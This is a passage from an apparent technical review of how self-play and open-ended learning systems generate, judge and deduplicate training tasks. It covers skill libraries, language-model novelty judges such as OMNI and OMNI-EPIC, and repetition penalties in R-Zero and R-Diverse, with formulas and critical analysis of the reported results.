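They compared this with an earlier method that pairs skills at random, training models on about 4,000 examples from each. On WildBench, a test of complex instructions, random pairing lowered the scores of all three instruction-tuned models. Llama-3-8B's score, for example, fell from 34.2 to 30.8 with random pairing but rose to 36.3 with combinations from the tree. The tree improved the other two models by less than half a point, so its main benefit was avoiding the losses from random pairing. A tree built from existing instructions can also limit a search for novelty, because it separates skills that people have rarely combined, and some of those combinations may be what the search should find.

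The proposer can also reject a bad combination while writing. In the system that Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Proposing*, describe, the proposer starts with several skills from a library, drafts a problem, checks it by running code, and can drop a skill that doesn't fit. Its final reward is

$$r = V \cdot \bigl(R_{\text{base}} + \mathbb{1}[s > 0]\,\lambda\,(1 - s)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is 1 if a verifier accepts the problem and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the solve rate of a separate model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for difficulty. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[s > 0]$ is 1 if the model ever solves the problem and 0 otherwise. Since $V$ multiplies everything else, an invalid problem gets a reward of 0 however hard it seems. A valid problem that the model never solves still gets the base reward, whereas ACES would discard it.

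Jiao and colleagues also choose categories of skill roughly in inverse proportion to the proposer's success in them, so a category in which 20% of the proposer's problems are valid comes up about four times as often as one in which 80% are. This stops the proposer from falling back on the skills it already combines well. But dropping awkward skills has the opposite effect, and a proposer that always dropped the unusual one would end up writing familiar problems.

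### What a fixed list leaves out

A system can distinguish tasks only by the skills on its list, however well it combines them. Finding the shortest route through a network and colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour are very different problems, but both count as graph theory. If their other labels are also the same, the second adds nothing new to the archive. A puzzle that depends on an idea missing from the list gets the closest existing labels.

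The list can also put similar puzzles in different niches. The 20 skills include conditional logic and array indexing, which many ordinary programs use. Whether the labelling model lists them for a given puzzle is partly arbitrary, but it changes the puzzle's niche. A count of filled niches is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which skills were on the list. Going from ten skills to 20 raised the number of possible niches from 1,024 to 21,699.

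A list of skills drawn from existing tasks is also biased toward skills that are already common. For *SPARQ*, Havrilla and colleagues used the skills most common in their starting problems, so a rare technique had no label, even if many of the new problems used it.

Pourcel and colleagues acknowledge that fixed features mostly limit their system to combinatorial creativity, or combining familiar elements in new ways. They suggest that a future system could add and remove features as it explores.

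### A library of skills that grows

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the set of skills change during training. A skill here is a package of instructions for writing one kind of task, with rules, hints, examples and a program that checks the result. The proposer uses these instructions to write a task, whereas Pourcel and colleagues use skills in ACES as labels to sort puzzles that have already been written.

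The system trains models on two kinds of task. In one, the solver reads a conversation and must call the right software function with the right details, for instance to book a restaurant table. In the other, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house in a logic puzzle. The proposer writes some tasks with a skill from the library and others without one. For function calls, each of the five training rounds uses 8,000 tasks, half of them written with a skill.

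For a valid task, the proposer earns the same reward as in R-Zero, $1 - 2\,|s - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. An invalid task earns nothing.

A task based on a skill must have the right format, satisfy the skill's own checking program, and have a reference answer that matches the solver's most common answer. Tasks written without a skill don't need to satisfy a checking program. For function calls, the solver makes ten attempts. If six of them match the reference answer, the solve rate is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. If six agree on some other answer, the reward is 0. During training, the proposer also loses some reward for tasks that share many words with others in the batch.

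The third check removes many faulty tasks, but it measures agreement, not correctness. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model, so they may make the same mistake and let a wrong reference answer pass. The check also discards sound tasks on which the solver makes the same error on most attempts, although those tasks might be useful for training.

Huang and colleagues' system chooses skills by how well they have worked in earlier tasks. Half of a skill's score depends on how often its tasks pass the structural checks, a quarter on how often the solver agrees with the reference answer, and a quarter on how often the difficulty is suitable. An untried skill gets double weight, and this bonus shrinks to 37% after eight uses. The scoring favours skills that already work, unlike the approach of Jiao and colleagues, which favours skills that give the proposer trouble.

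After each round, a third component, the controller, revises skills that led to invalid tasks and retires those whose tasks are no longer suitably difficult. It also turns promising tasks from the unguided half into new skills. The library for function calls started with 15 skills and gained about 20 a round.

Huang and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct to test which parts mattered, removing them one at a time. The scores are averages over seven sets of function-call tests.

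| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 60.2 |
| Self-play without skills | 64.1 |
| Library fixed at the first 15 skills | 64.4 |
| Skills chosen with equal probability | 64.8 |
| Proposer left untrained | 64.6 |
| Tasks judged by the original solver only | 63.7 |
| Full system | 66.7 |

The fixed library improved on self-play without skills by only 0.3 points, while the growing one improved on it by 2.6. When Huang and colleagues trained the solver only on tasks written with skills, with no unguided tasks, it did worse on API-Bank, one of the two sources of tests. A proposer that only uses skills already in the library cannot discover kinds of tasks that the library lacks.

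The advantage was much larger for a model that could hardly write valid tasks unaided. Ministral-3-8B rose from 20.7 to 63.6 with skills, but only to 20.8 without them. For the logic puzzles, self-play without skills produced too few valid puzzles to train on. With skills, all five models improved by 1.0 to 12.0 points. Much of the benefit of skills may therefore come from making more tasks valid, with greater variety as a further benefit.

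As evidence of variety, Huang and colleagues counted the skills that led to at least one accepted task, which reached 86 after five rounds. Since a few skills might account for most tasks, they also computed an effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Bigr)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of accepted tasks that come from skill $j$. Two skills used equally often give an effective number of 2, and two skills used 90% and 10% of the time give about 1.4. The effective number grew to 46, so the proposer did not rely on only a few skills.

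Whether these amount to 46 kinds of task depends on how different the skills are, and some are very narrow. One, which is classed in the library as a specialisation, is booking a table at a restaurant found in an earlier search. The proposer's hint for it is to "vary the city, cuisine, maximum price, date, and time", which is likely to produce trivial variants. Another is scheduling a meeting after checking when people are free. Both require the solver to copy a detail from an earlier result into the next function call, so they might count as one skill under a broader description.

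The test for admitting new skills does little to prevent such overlap. The controller rejects a candidate if its wording is too similar to that of an existing skill, so it could admit the same procedure twice, once described for restaurants and once for hotels.

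## Asking a language model whether a task is interestingly new

A person would quickly see that booking a restaurant table and booking a hotel room take much the same skill. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model make such judgements. They call it a model of interestingness, where "interesting" means roughly that a task is both new enough and worth learning.

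Researchers have tried many measures of novelty, diversity and exploration, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a system optimising one of them tends to find a way to score well without doing anything interesting. They cite Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People can't define an interesting task precisely either, but they often recognise one. Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them, so Zhang and colleagues expected the models to have absorbed some of this ability.

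### Learnable but dull tasks

OMNI adds the judge to an existing way of choosing tasks, which favours those with high learning progress. Learning progress measures how much an agent's success rate on a task has changed recently:

$$\text{LP} = \bigl|\, f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}}) \,\bigr|$$

Here $p_{\text{recent}}$ is a running average of the success rate, $p_{\text{gradual}}$ is a slower-moving one, and $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates. A task on which the agent has just improved from 10% to 30% gets a lot of practice. A task that is stuck at 0% or that the agent has mastered gets hardly any. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to tasks it is starting to forget.

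Learning progress filters out impossible and mastered tasks, but not dull ones. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that spends forever rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns, improving a little at each. If one useful task and nine trivial variants show the same learning progress, the variants take up 90% of the training.

OMNI gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. It then multiplies the weight of each uninteresting task by 0.001. In the example, the nine variants together would have a weight of 0.009, compared with 1 for the useful task, so their share of training would fall from 90% to about 0.9%.

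Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. They counted 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 dull variants of these that specified a number, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that they treated as beyond the agent's ability. They also tested it with GPT-4 as the judge in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as going to a ball and then opening a door.

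A third test, in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in the kitchen.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter: interesting and dull tasks (of 105) | Crafter: interesting tasks only (of 15) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen |
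|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and a model's judgement | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

With learning progress alone, the agent in Crafter spent much of its training on the numbered repeats. Adding the judge raised its average success rate on the interesting tasks from 52% to 78%. The agent also learned more tasks overall, even though it seldom practised the dull ones. An agent that can reliably collect wood presumably needs little extra practice to collect seven pieces.

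The kitchen result is harder to attribute to interestingness. The version that used only learning progress drew its new tasks from a random generator, and most were too hard. GPT-4 may have done better largely because it proposed feasible tasks.

The Crafter comparison is cleaner, but the judge's problem was easy. Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were dull, and a rule that ignored numbers would have identified all the repeats. GPT-3's judgements worked almost as well as an oracle that supplied the intended answers. The method also outperformed learning progress alone when the dull tasks were synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood") or combinations of two interesting tasks, which a rule about numbers would miss. These tests show that a model can recognise several obvious kinds of redundancy, but they don't show whether it can recognise subtle ones.

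### Proposing and checking tasks in OMNI-EPIC

In OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues extended the idea from choosing tasks to building whole simulated worlds. Their system starts with three example tasks for a small wheeled robot and repeats this loop:

1. Pick a task at random from the archive and use embeddings to retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including ones that earlier agents failed to learn.
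2. Show these tasks to a language model and ask for a new one that is learnable and interesting.
3. Have a model write the task as Python code, which sets up the world, simulates each step, gives rewards and ends the attempt. If the code does not run, return the error messages for correction, up to five times.
4. Retrieve the archived tasks closest to the new one, and ask a model whether the new task is interesting compared with them. If it is not, discard it.
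5. Train an agent on the task, starting from a copy of the agent that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. Check the result with a separate piece of code. If the agent succeeded, store the task as solved. If it failed, have a model revise the environment and try again, and after a set number of failures store the task as failed.

In one run, one agent had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another had learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent that started with the moving-segment skill learned to cross it. Failures also influence later proposals. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms no longer involved pushing objects across them.

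The archive was too large for the prompt, so Faldor and colleagues showed the model only a selection of similar tasks. Very different tasks would have given the model a better idea of the archive's range, but the researchers wanted it to use earlier tasks as stepping stones. For example, a bridge with gaps is a better starting point for a harder bridge than a ball-kicking task is.

The drawback is that the model is shown only one neighbourhood of the archive. Given several ball-kicking tasks, it might propose delivering a box to a marked spot when the archive already holds a dozen delivery tasks that it was not shown. Step 4 can catch this because it searches the archive for tasks similar to the new one, not to the examples that inspired it. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to research, in which a scientist gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether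 it is new. They also suggest that models judge ideas more easily than they invent them, and that showing a model only part of the archive might help its creativity.

### Results with and without the judge

Training an agent on every task is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 iterations without training and assumed that every task was solvable. None of the three example tasks had moving objects, but the run produced tasks with moving platforms, levers, buttons, and balls to be kicked past moving obstacles.

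They then compared the full system with one without an archive and one without a model of interestingness. To measure variety, they embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, laid a grid over the result and counted the occupied cells. Over three runs of each version, the full system filled significantly more cells than either of the others.

Three runs are very few for such a claim. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of one version beat every run of the other, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20. An exact version of their test with one value per run therefore cannot reach the reported significance, which is below 0.05. The measure also has the weaknesses of embeddings, since a change of setting can move a task into a new cell.

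It is also unclear which use of the judgement helped. The version without interestingness lacked both the request for interesting tasks in step 2 and the check in step 4. In the run with training that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the check rejected only one. The request may therefore have accounted for most of the benefit, at least in short runs.

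Another measure, used in five runs of each version with training, counts the tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that an agent eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system again did significantly better, and its count kept rising throughout the runs. But the third condition gives an advantage to a system that already selects tasks by a model's rating of interest. If the model wrongly rates trivial variants as new, the system produces them and the measure counts them as progress.

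Faldor and colleagues also compared the system's judgments with those of 50 people on whether the agent had completed its task, and found 72.7% agreement. This result is not evidence about how well the system judges interestingness.

### Searching for a model's abilities

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a similar check to find out what a language model can and cannot do. One model, the scientist, proposes tasks, and another, the subject, attempts them. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive instead of a cluster of similar tasks. It writes each task as a program with instructions and a scoring method, then compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and keeps it only if it is "interestingly new".

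With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 accepted tasks, which fell into 25 groups. Each task cost about ten cents. Some tasks exposed odd failures. For example, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but made a mistake when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat".

After 5,000 rounds, the scientist still accepted around 20% of new proposals. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. That may be right, but a judge that wrongly accepted one trivial variant in five would produce the same rate even after the scientist had run out of new ideas.

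A similar doubt applies to the comparison of scientists. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it accepted 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. The tasks were visibly more unusual, and included inventing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. However, the scientist both writes the tasks and decides which are new, so some of the increase may come from Sonnet 3.5 accepting tasks as new more readily. In a large survey, people considered 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid, and largely agreed with the automatic scoring. The survey did not test whether people would consider the tasks new.

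### Keeping the better of two similar entries

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) judges novelty separately from quality. Its system recommends things such as companies to buy or papers to read, each with a written reason. For each new recommendation, the system retrieves the three nearest entries in its archive and asks a model whether the recommendation is novel, yes or no. If it is, it joins the archive immediately. If not, the model compares it with the single nearest entry, without being told which of the two is new, and the better one stays. The same rule could be used for an archive of tasks.

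OMNI-EPIC discards a task that fails the novelty check, even if it is a much better version of an old one. Ishida and colleagues keep such improvements, as MAP-Elites does within a cell, but they don't need to define the cells in advance. They also judge tasks with a model from a different family than the one that writes them, because models tend to rate their own output higher.

This rule admits novel entries even when they are poor. When the system proposed companies for Disney to buy, the entries in the final archive averaged only 2.91 out of 10 for quality, the best result of the three versions tested. A task generator that used this rule would also need a minimal criterion.

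All three versions used the same novelty check, so the experiments do not show how well it works. Its effect varied with the subject and the writing model. After 1,000 evaluations, the full system's archive held between 54 and 789 entries. Switching to another embedding model did not change which version had the largest archive in any of the four subjects tested, although that comparison used one run each.

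### Agreement between models and people

Most of the evidence on language models as judges of novelty concerns research ideas. In the most favourable results, strong models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *InsightPro* (2026) compares model judges with three experts who rated 72 machine-written ideas on six qualities, including novelty. Averaged over the six, the correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. For Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, it was 0.43. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 and human annotators agreed on which of two proposals was more original in about 72% of 60 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

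Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They had models read the background to published papers and write research questions. For each of 50 papers, two experts and two models then decided whether GPT-5.5's best question or the paper's own was less obvious.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
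|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the papers, but an expert and a model agreed on only 22% to 40%. The experts found many of the generated questions narrow, like small adjustments to the background papers phrased as gaps in knowledge. Embeddings did not reveal this narrowness either, since the papers' own questions were closer to the background than the generated ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to write a question that the judges would score highly. That might explain part of the models' preference, but not why the experts preferred the papers' own questions.

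The two sets of results are compatible. All the ideas in *InsightPro*'s comparison came from AI systems, so a general preference for machine-written text would not have affected their order. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared machine-written questions with human ones, where such a preference matters a great deal. A task generator usually compares machine-written tasks with one another, which is closer to *InsightPro*'s comparison, the more favourable case.

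Leniency is a more serious problem for a filter. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models' ratings of research ideas cluster in the upper middle of the scale, whereas experts rate weak ideas harshly. The correlation between model and expert ratings doesn't reveal this, because it measures how scores vary together, not how high they are. A model could rank tasks much as an expert would and still let nearly all of them into the archive. Developers could reduce this risk by using examples labelled by people to set the threshold.

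### Interest and difficulty

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with college-level mathematics and 12 language models to rate how interesting and how difficult they found problems from school competitions and altered versions of them. They compared the average ratings by squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For interestingness, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.78 against the human averages, and one half of the participants scored 0.72 against the other half. The best models therefore predicted average human interest about as well as other people did, although the test had only 18 problems.

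Although the models agreed with the average human answer, most gave a much narrower range of answers than people, who often disagreed about the same problem. Pools of several models came much closer to the human spread than most single models did.

The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The squared correlation between the two averaged 0.47 within individual people's ratings, but was 0.9 or higher for reasoning models. If a proposer is already rewarded for difficulty, a judge that rates hard problems as interesting mostly repeats information that the solve rate provides, and a difficult variant of an old problem may pass as interesting. Asking the judge whether a task requires different work from its neighbours might avoid this confusion, but Mishra and colleagues did not test that question.

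### Changing the wording of the question

A model's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired ideas from highly rated conference papers, which reviewers had praised as original, with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt. They asked six models to pick the more novel idea in each pair. In one prompt, they told the models that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. This change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and altered its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

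Two conflicting verdicts can't both be right, so the verdicts are unstable even if some of the labels are wrong. A developer couldn't fix this by finding one good prompt, because the same change helped some models and harmed others. The shifts were smaller when judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on one idea, which is closer to what a task filter does. For example, GPT-5.4's score on the same human-written ideas differed by about 15 points between two wordings of the prompt. This result is less worrying for task generators, although the overall score can hide changes in individual verdicts that cancel out.

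When Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five abstracts of related work for each idea, accuracy rose for some models and stayed the same or fell for others. They examined ten cases in which adding the abstracts had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one, a judge had rightly called a combination of two concepts novel, but rejected it after seeing a separate paper on each concept. In another, a judge had rightly called an idea a routine combination, but then accepted it as novel because none of the five abstracts contained the whole idea.

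OMNI-EPIC, *Automated Capability Discovery* and *QD-Rec* all show their judges only a few neighbours, so they risk both errors. A bridge with gaps and moving segments might look redundant beside one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, even though crossing it requires a new combination of skills. A familiar task could look new if the embedding search failed to retrieve its closest match. Checking a task against an archive should still be easier than checking a research idea against everything ever published, because the archive is finite and fully recorded.

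A developer can easily measure this instability by asking the judge about the same tasks in several wordings and counting the changed verdicts. Repeating one prompt is less informative. Sternlicht and colleagues combined three to six answers for each verdict, and the verdicts still changed with the wording.

### Human taste and unfamiliar tasks

A language model that agreed perfectly with people about which tasks are interesting might still be the wrong judge for an artificial learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that it in effect judges tasks by what a human would want to learn next. An artificial learner differs from a person in structure and knowledge, so it may learn most from tasks that would bore or baffle a person. They add that a language model has no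 special insight into what it could itself learn next, and that in areas outside human intuition it may be unable to tell promising directions from dead ends.

If they are right, the search could lose both the rejected tasks and everything that might have grown from them, because a task that never enters the archive cannot serve as a stepping stone. A judge with firm ideas about what is worthwhile might have discarded some of the unlikely ancestors of Picbreeder's pictures. Faldor and colleagues could not detect such losses in OMNI-EPIC's experiments because they trained no agents on rejected tasks. Training agents on a random sample of rejected tasks would be a direct test.

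Faldor and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They concede that their system may produce worlds similar to those in the models' training data, but argue that such worlds would still be useful. They also report that they searched online for the same environments and found none. They suggest that a growing archive could let the judge go well beyond human data, since each decision depends on discoveries that no person has written about, but they leave this question to future research.

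The last argument is plausible for novelty, since a model can compare a strange new task with strange earlier ones without having seen anything like them in training. It is weaker for whether a task is worthwhile, the other half of interestingness, because the archive records what an agent has learned but not which strange task would help it next.

An experiment with pictures suggests how models choose by their own preferences. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with models that can see images. In the basic version, the models kept returning to the same favourites, and the collections contained dozens of insignificant variations on the same form. The models' lineages also moved in smaller steps than human ones. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a similar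 car bred by models came from a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

This is indirect evidence about novelty checks, because the models were choosing pictures they liked, but it suggests that one model's taste is narrower than a crowd's. Earle and colleagues got more varied collections by giving the model up to 1,000 different personalities, and by one measure these were as varied as the human collection. However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in the collections with many personalities were noisy, uninterpretable patterns, which inflated that measure.

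Zhang and colleagues warn that if training rewards a generator for tasks that a model judges interesting, the judge's approval may eventually stop being a good sign of interest. They propose continually updating the judge with new human ratings. OMNI-EPIC, *Automated Capability Discovery* and *QD-Rec* optimise less strongly against the judge because they don't train the model that writes the proposals. Some optimisation remains because accepted entries return to the prompt as examples. In the early trials of ACES, simple puzzles with impressive descriptions spread this way.

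## Penalising repetition while the proposer is trained

OMNI-EPIC and the other systems with a novelty judge never retrain the model that writes the tasks. When the proposer's reward includes novelty, training gradually makes copies rarer.

Penalising repetition during training requires a fast comparison, because the system must score every task the proposer writes, including those it would never have kept. The comparison must also be hard to exploit, because training gradually favours whatever copies it misses.

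The effect of a repetition penalty also depends on the training algorithm. R-Zero and many later systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards of a group of outputs and reinforces those above the group's average. If every question in a group loses 0.3 for repetition, the gaps between their rewards stay the same and the penalty has no effect. The penalty works only while the proposer occasionally writes a less repetitive question that can score above the group's average.

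### R-Zero's penalty within a batch

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same base model, one as proposer and one as solver. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. Questions on which three to seven answers agree go into the solver's training set, with the most common answer as the answer key.

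To penalise repetition, the system computes the BLEU score, which counts shared runs of words, for every pair of questions in a batch. It merges questions into clusters as long as the average BLEU score between them is above 0.5. Each question then loses an amount equal to its cluster's share of the batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x_i) = \min(s_i,\; 1 - s_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|C_i|}{B}$$

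Here $s_i$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one, $|C_i|$ is the number of questions in the cluster, $B$ is the number in the batch, and $\lambda$ is a weight, which Huang and colleagues set to 1.

If half the answers to a question agree, and the question belongs to a cluster of 3 in a batch of 8, it earns $0.5 - 0.375 = 0.125$. A question in the same batch with an agreement of 0.3 and no others in its cluster earns $0.3 - 0.125 = 0.175$. The second question earns a higher reward even though its difficulty suits the solver less well.

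This result depends on the scale of the difficulty term. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) also gives the term as $\min(s, 1-s)$, but the R-Zero paper gives it as $1 - 2\,|s - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which is twice as large, and replaces any negative total with zero. Under the R-Zero formula, the penalty has half the relative weight. The copy would earn 0.625 and the original question 0.475, so training would favour the copy.

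The penalty is also much better at preventing complete collapse than at encouraging breadth. If the proposer divides a batch evenly among $K$ kinds of question, and BLEU groups the questions correctly, the penalty for each question is $1/K$. Going from one kind to two lowers the penalty by 0.5 per question, but going from ten to twenty lowers it by only 0.05. In a batch of 128, the size that Huang and colleagues list, three near-copies are penalised by about 0.02 each.

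Even so, the penalty helped. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 49.07 to 45.76 on mathematics tests and from 31.15 to 28.73 on general reasoning. They chose BLEU for speed and note that any other measure of similarity could replace it.

Later systems have kept the penalty, with very different effects. Selvendran and Zhang added a reward for questions on which three solvers disagree, and found that the repetition penalty averaged only 0.001 to 0.004 during training. They take this as a sign that disagreement promotes variety by itself. But a penalty that low shows only that grouping the questions by BLEU produced hardly any large clusters, and the questions may have differed in substance or only in wording.

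*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) gives a similar penalty a weight of 10, so a question loses its entire reward once a tenth of the pool resembles it. The system uses the score to select among pools of questions rather than to train a proposer, which puts less optimisation pressure on the same kind of measure.

### Why the penalty fell while repetition rose

Under R-Zero, Qwen3-4B improves for three rounds and then declines, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaks after the first round. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call diversity illusion, in which the questions count as varied under the penalty but keep exercising the same few skills. While R-Zero's penalty fell over several rounds, its questions became more similar both to those of earlier rounds and to others in the same round.

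One cause is that the penalty compares questions only within a batch. The proposer gets the same prompt every time, without a list of past questions, so it can drop one kind of question and return to it a round later without being penalised. Li and colleagues found three questions from different rounds that all asked how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. The first two have a BLEU score of about 0.63, so R-Zero would probably have clustered them together if they had appeared in the same batch. The three questions are therefore better evidence that the penalty should also cover earlier rounds than that BLEU misses rewordings, which is how Li and colleagues present them.

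The other cause is that BLEU compares only wording, which another pair of questions shows more clearly. The first is how many ways there are to paint 10 houses in a row with 3 colours if neighbouring houses must be different colours. In the second, a mayor chooses from 10 colours for 20 houses under the same rule. With $k$ colours and $n$ houses, there are $k$ choices for the first house and $k-1$ for each of the rest, so the answer is $k(k-1)^{n-1}$, which is 1,536 for the first question. A solver that knows this formula learns almost nothing from the second question. R-Zero's threshold would likewise miss the match between the farm and garage questions, but would group the farm question with the one about possible numbers of rabbits.

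Two other experiments support the diagnosis. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs*, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again only as the questions became much longer. Longer questions contain more different word pairs, so the recovery did not mean that the proposer had found new kinds of task. Yu and colleagues add that the questions became harder mainly because they were longer, without requiring deeper reasoning.

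*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a proposer whose questions became less varied, with nearly all of the loss occurring between the first and second rounds. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the questions overlap in wording, stayed flat throughout. A remedy that begins after the first round may therefore come too late, and a designer who tracks only word overlap would not know that one was needed.

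Besides repetition, another possible explanation for R-Zero's decline is training on wrong answers, which could lower the scores even if every question were new. The solver learns from its own most common answers, which become less reliable as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues checked these answers against GPT-4o's and found that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

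Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers fully explain the decline, because no particular error rate seems to trigger it. In a separate check by Gemini, 70.6% of the answers were right when the 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked, compared with 48.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model at its peak. They suggest that a loss of diversity may be a more fundamental cause. But a larger model may tolerate more errors, so their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

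### A memory of earlier questions

R-Diverse extends the comparison to earlier rounds by keeping a memory, which serves as its archive. After each round, the system stores the embeddings of all questions with suitable difficulty, which means an agreement of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. It then compares each new question with everything stored. If $\phi(q)$ is the embedding of the new question and $M$ is the memory, the two similarities are

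$$P_{\max} = \max_{e \in M} \cos(\phi(q), e), \qquad P_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{e \in M} \cos(\phi(q), e)$$

The maximum similarity to earlier questions, which corresponds to the nearest-neighbour distance, detects a close copy of any one of them. A question with no exact match may still lie in a region the proposer has already covered heavily, and the mean similarity, which corresponds to the mean distance, detects this.

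The penalty counts only the part of each similarity above a threshold:

$$P_{\text{memory}} = \gamma\,\max(0,\, P_{\max} - \tau_{\max}) + (1 - \gamma)\,\max(0,\, P_{\text{mean}} - \tau_{\text{mean}})$$

Li and colleagues set the thresholds to 0.5 for the maximum similarity and 0.25 for the mean, and weighted the two parts equally ($\gamma = 0.5$). A question with a maximum similarity of 0.8 and a mean similarity of 0.35 loses $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.20$. Once both similarities are below their thresholds, the proposer gains nothing by lowering them further, which should weaken the incentive to write nonsense.

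The full reward subtracts both this penalty and the one for repetition within the batch from $\min(s, 1-s)$. This reduces the reward for copying but doesn't rule copying out. An exact copy of a stored question has a maximum similarity of 1, so with a mean similarity of 0.35 it loses 0.30. If half the solver's answers agree, the copy still receives 0.20 before the batch penalty. An original question on which 90% of the answers agree receives only 0.10. A proposer that rarely produces original questions of suitable difficulty may therefore still get a higher reward by repeating old ones.

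If the proposer keeps moving to new kinds of question, the solver may forget how to answer the old ones. Li and colleagues therefore also use the memory to supply 30% of the solver's training questions. The proposer receives no reward for these repeated questions.

### Comparing solver code

A longer memory would not help much if the system still compared only wording. R-Diverse therefore translates each question into a short program before comparing it:

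1. A code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns the question into a Python function that represents the solution procedure.
2. The prompt tells it to replace names such as "apple" or "speed" with neutral ones such as $x$ and $y$, and to move the question's numbers into a list of inputs at the top of the function.
3. A second model, which specialises in code, computes an embedding of the function.
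4. The system uses the cosine similarity of these embeddings for both the batch penalty and the memory penalty.

The question about chickens and rabbits becomes a function that takes two numbers, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and solves $x + y = n_1$ and $2x + 4y = n_2$. The garage question should become the same function, while the question about possible numbers of rabbits should become a different one.

The translation can also introduce errors. Two programs can solve the same problem in different ways, for instance by applying the formula for painted houses or by listing every arrangement, so equivalent questions may have embeddings that are far apart. Li and colleagues set the code-writing model to produce its most probable output, which should make its choices more consistent. They also argue that even an imperfect program usually preserves the structure of the solution.

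The prompt also tells the model to guess what a faulty question was meant to ask and write a program for that. In one of its examples, a question asks for a velocity and gives a distance, a time and an irrelevant voltage, and the program divides distance by time. This stops some nonsense from scoring as novel, but the comparison then can't detect faulty questions. R-Diverse leaves that to the difficulty filter, which removes questions on which the solver's answers agree too little.

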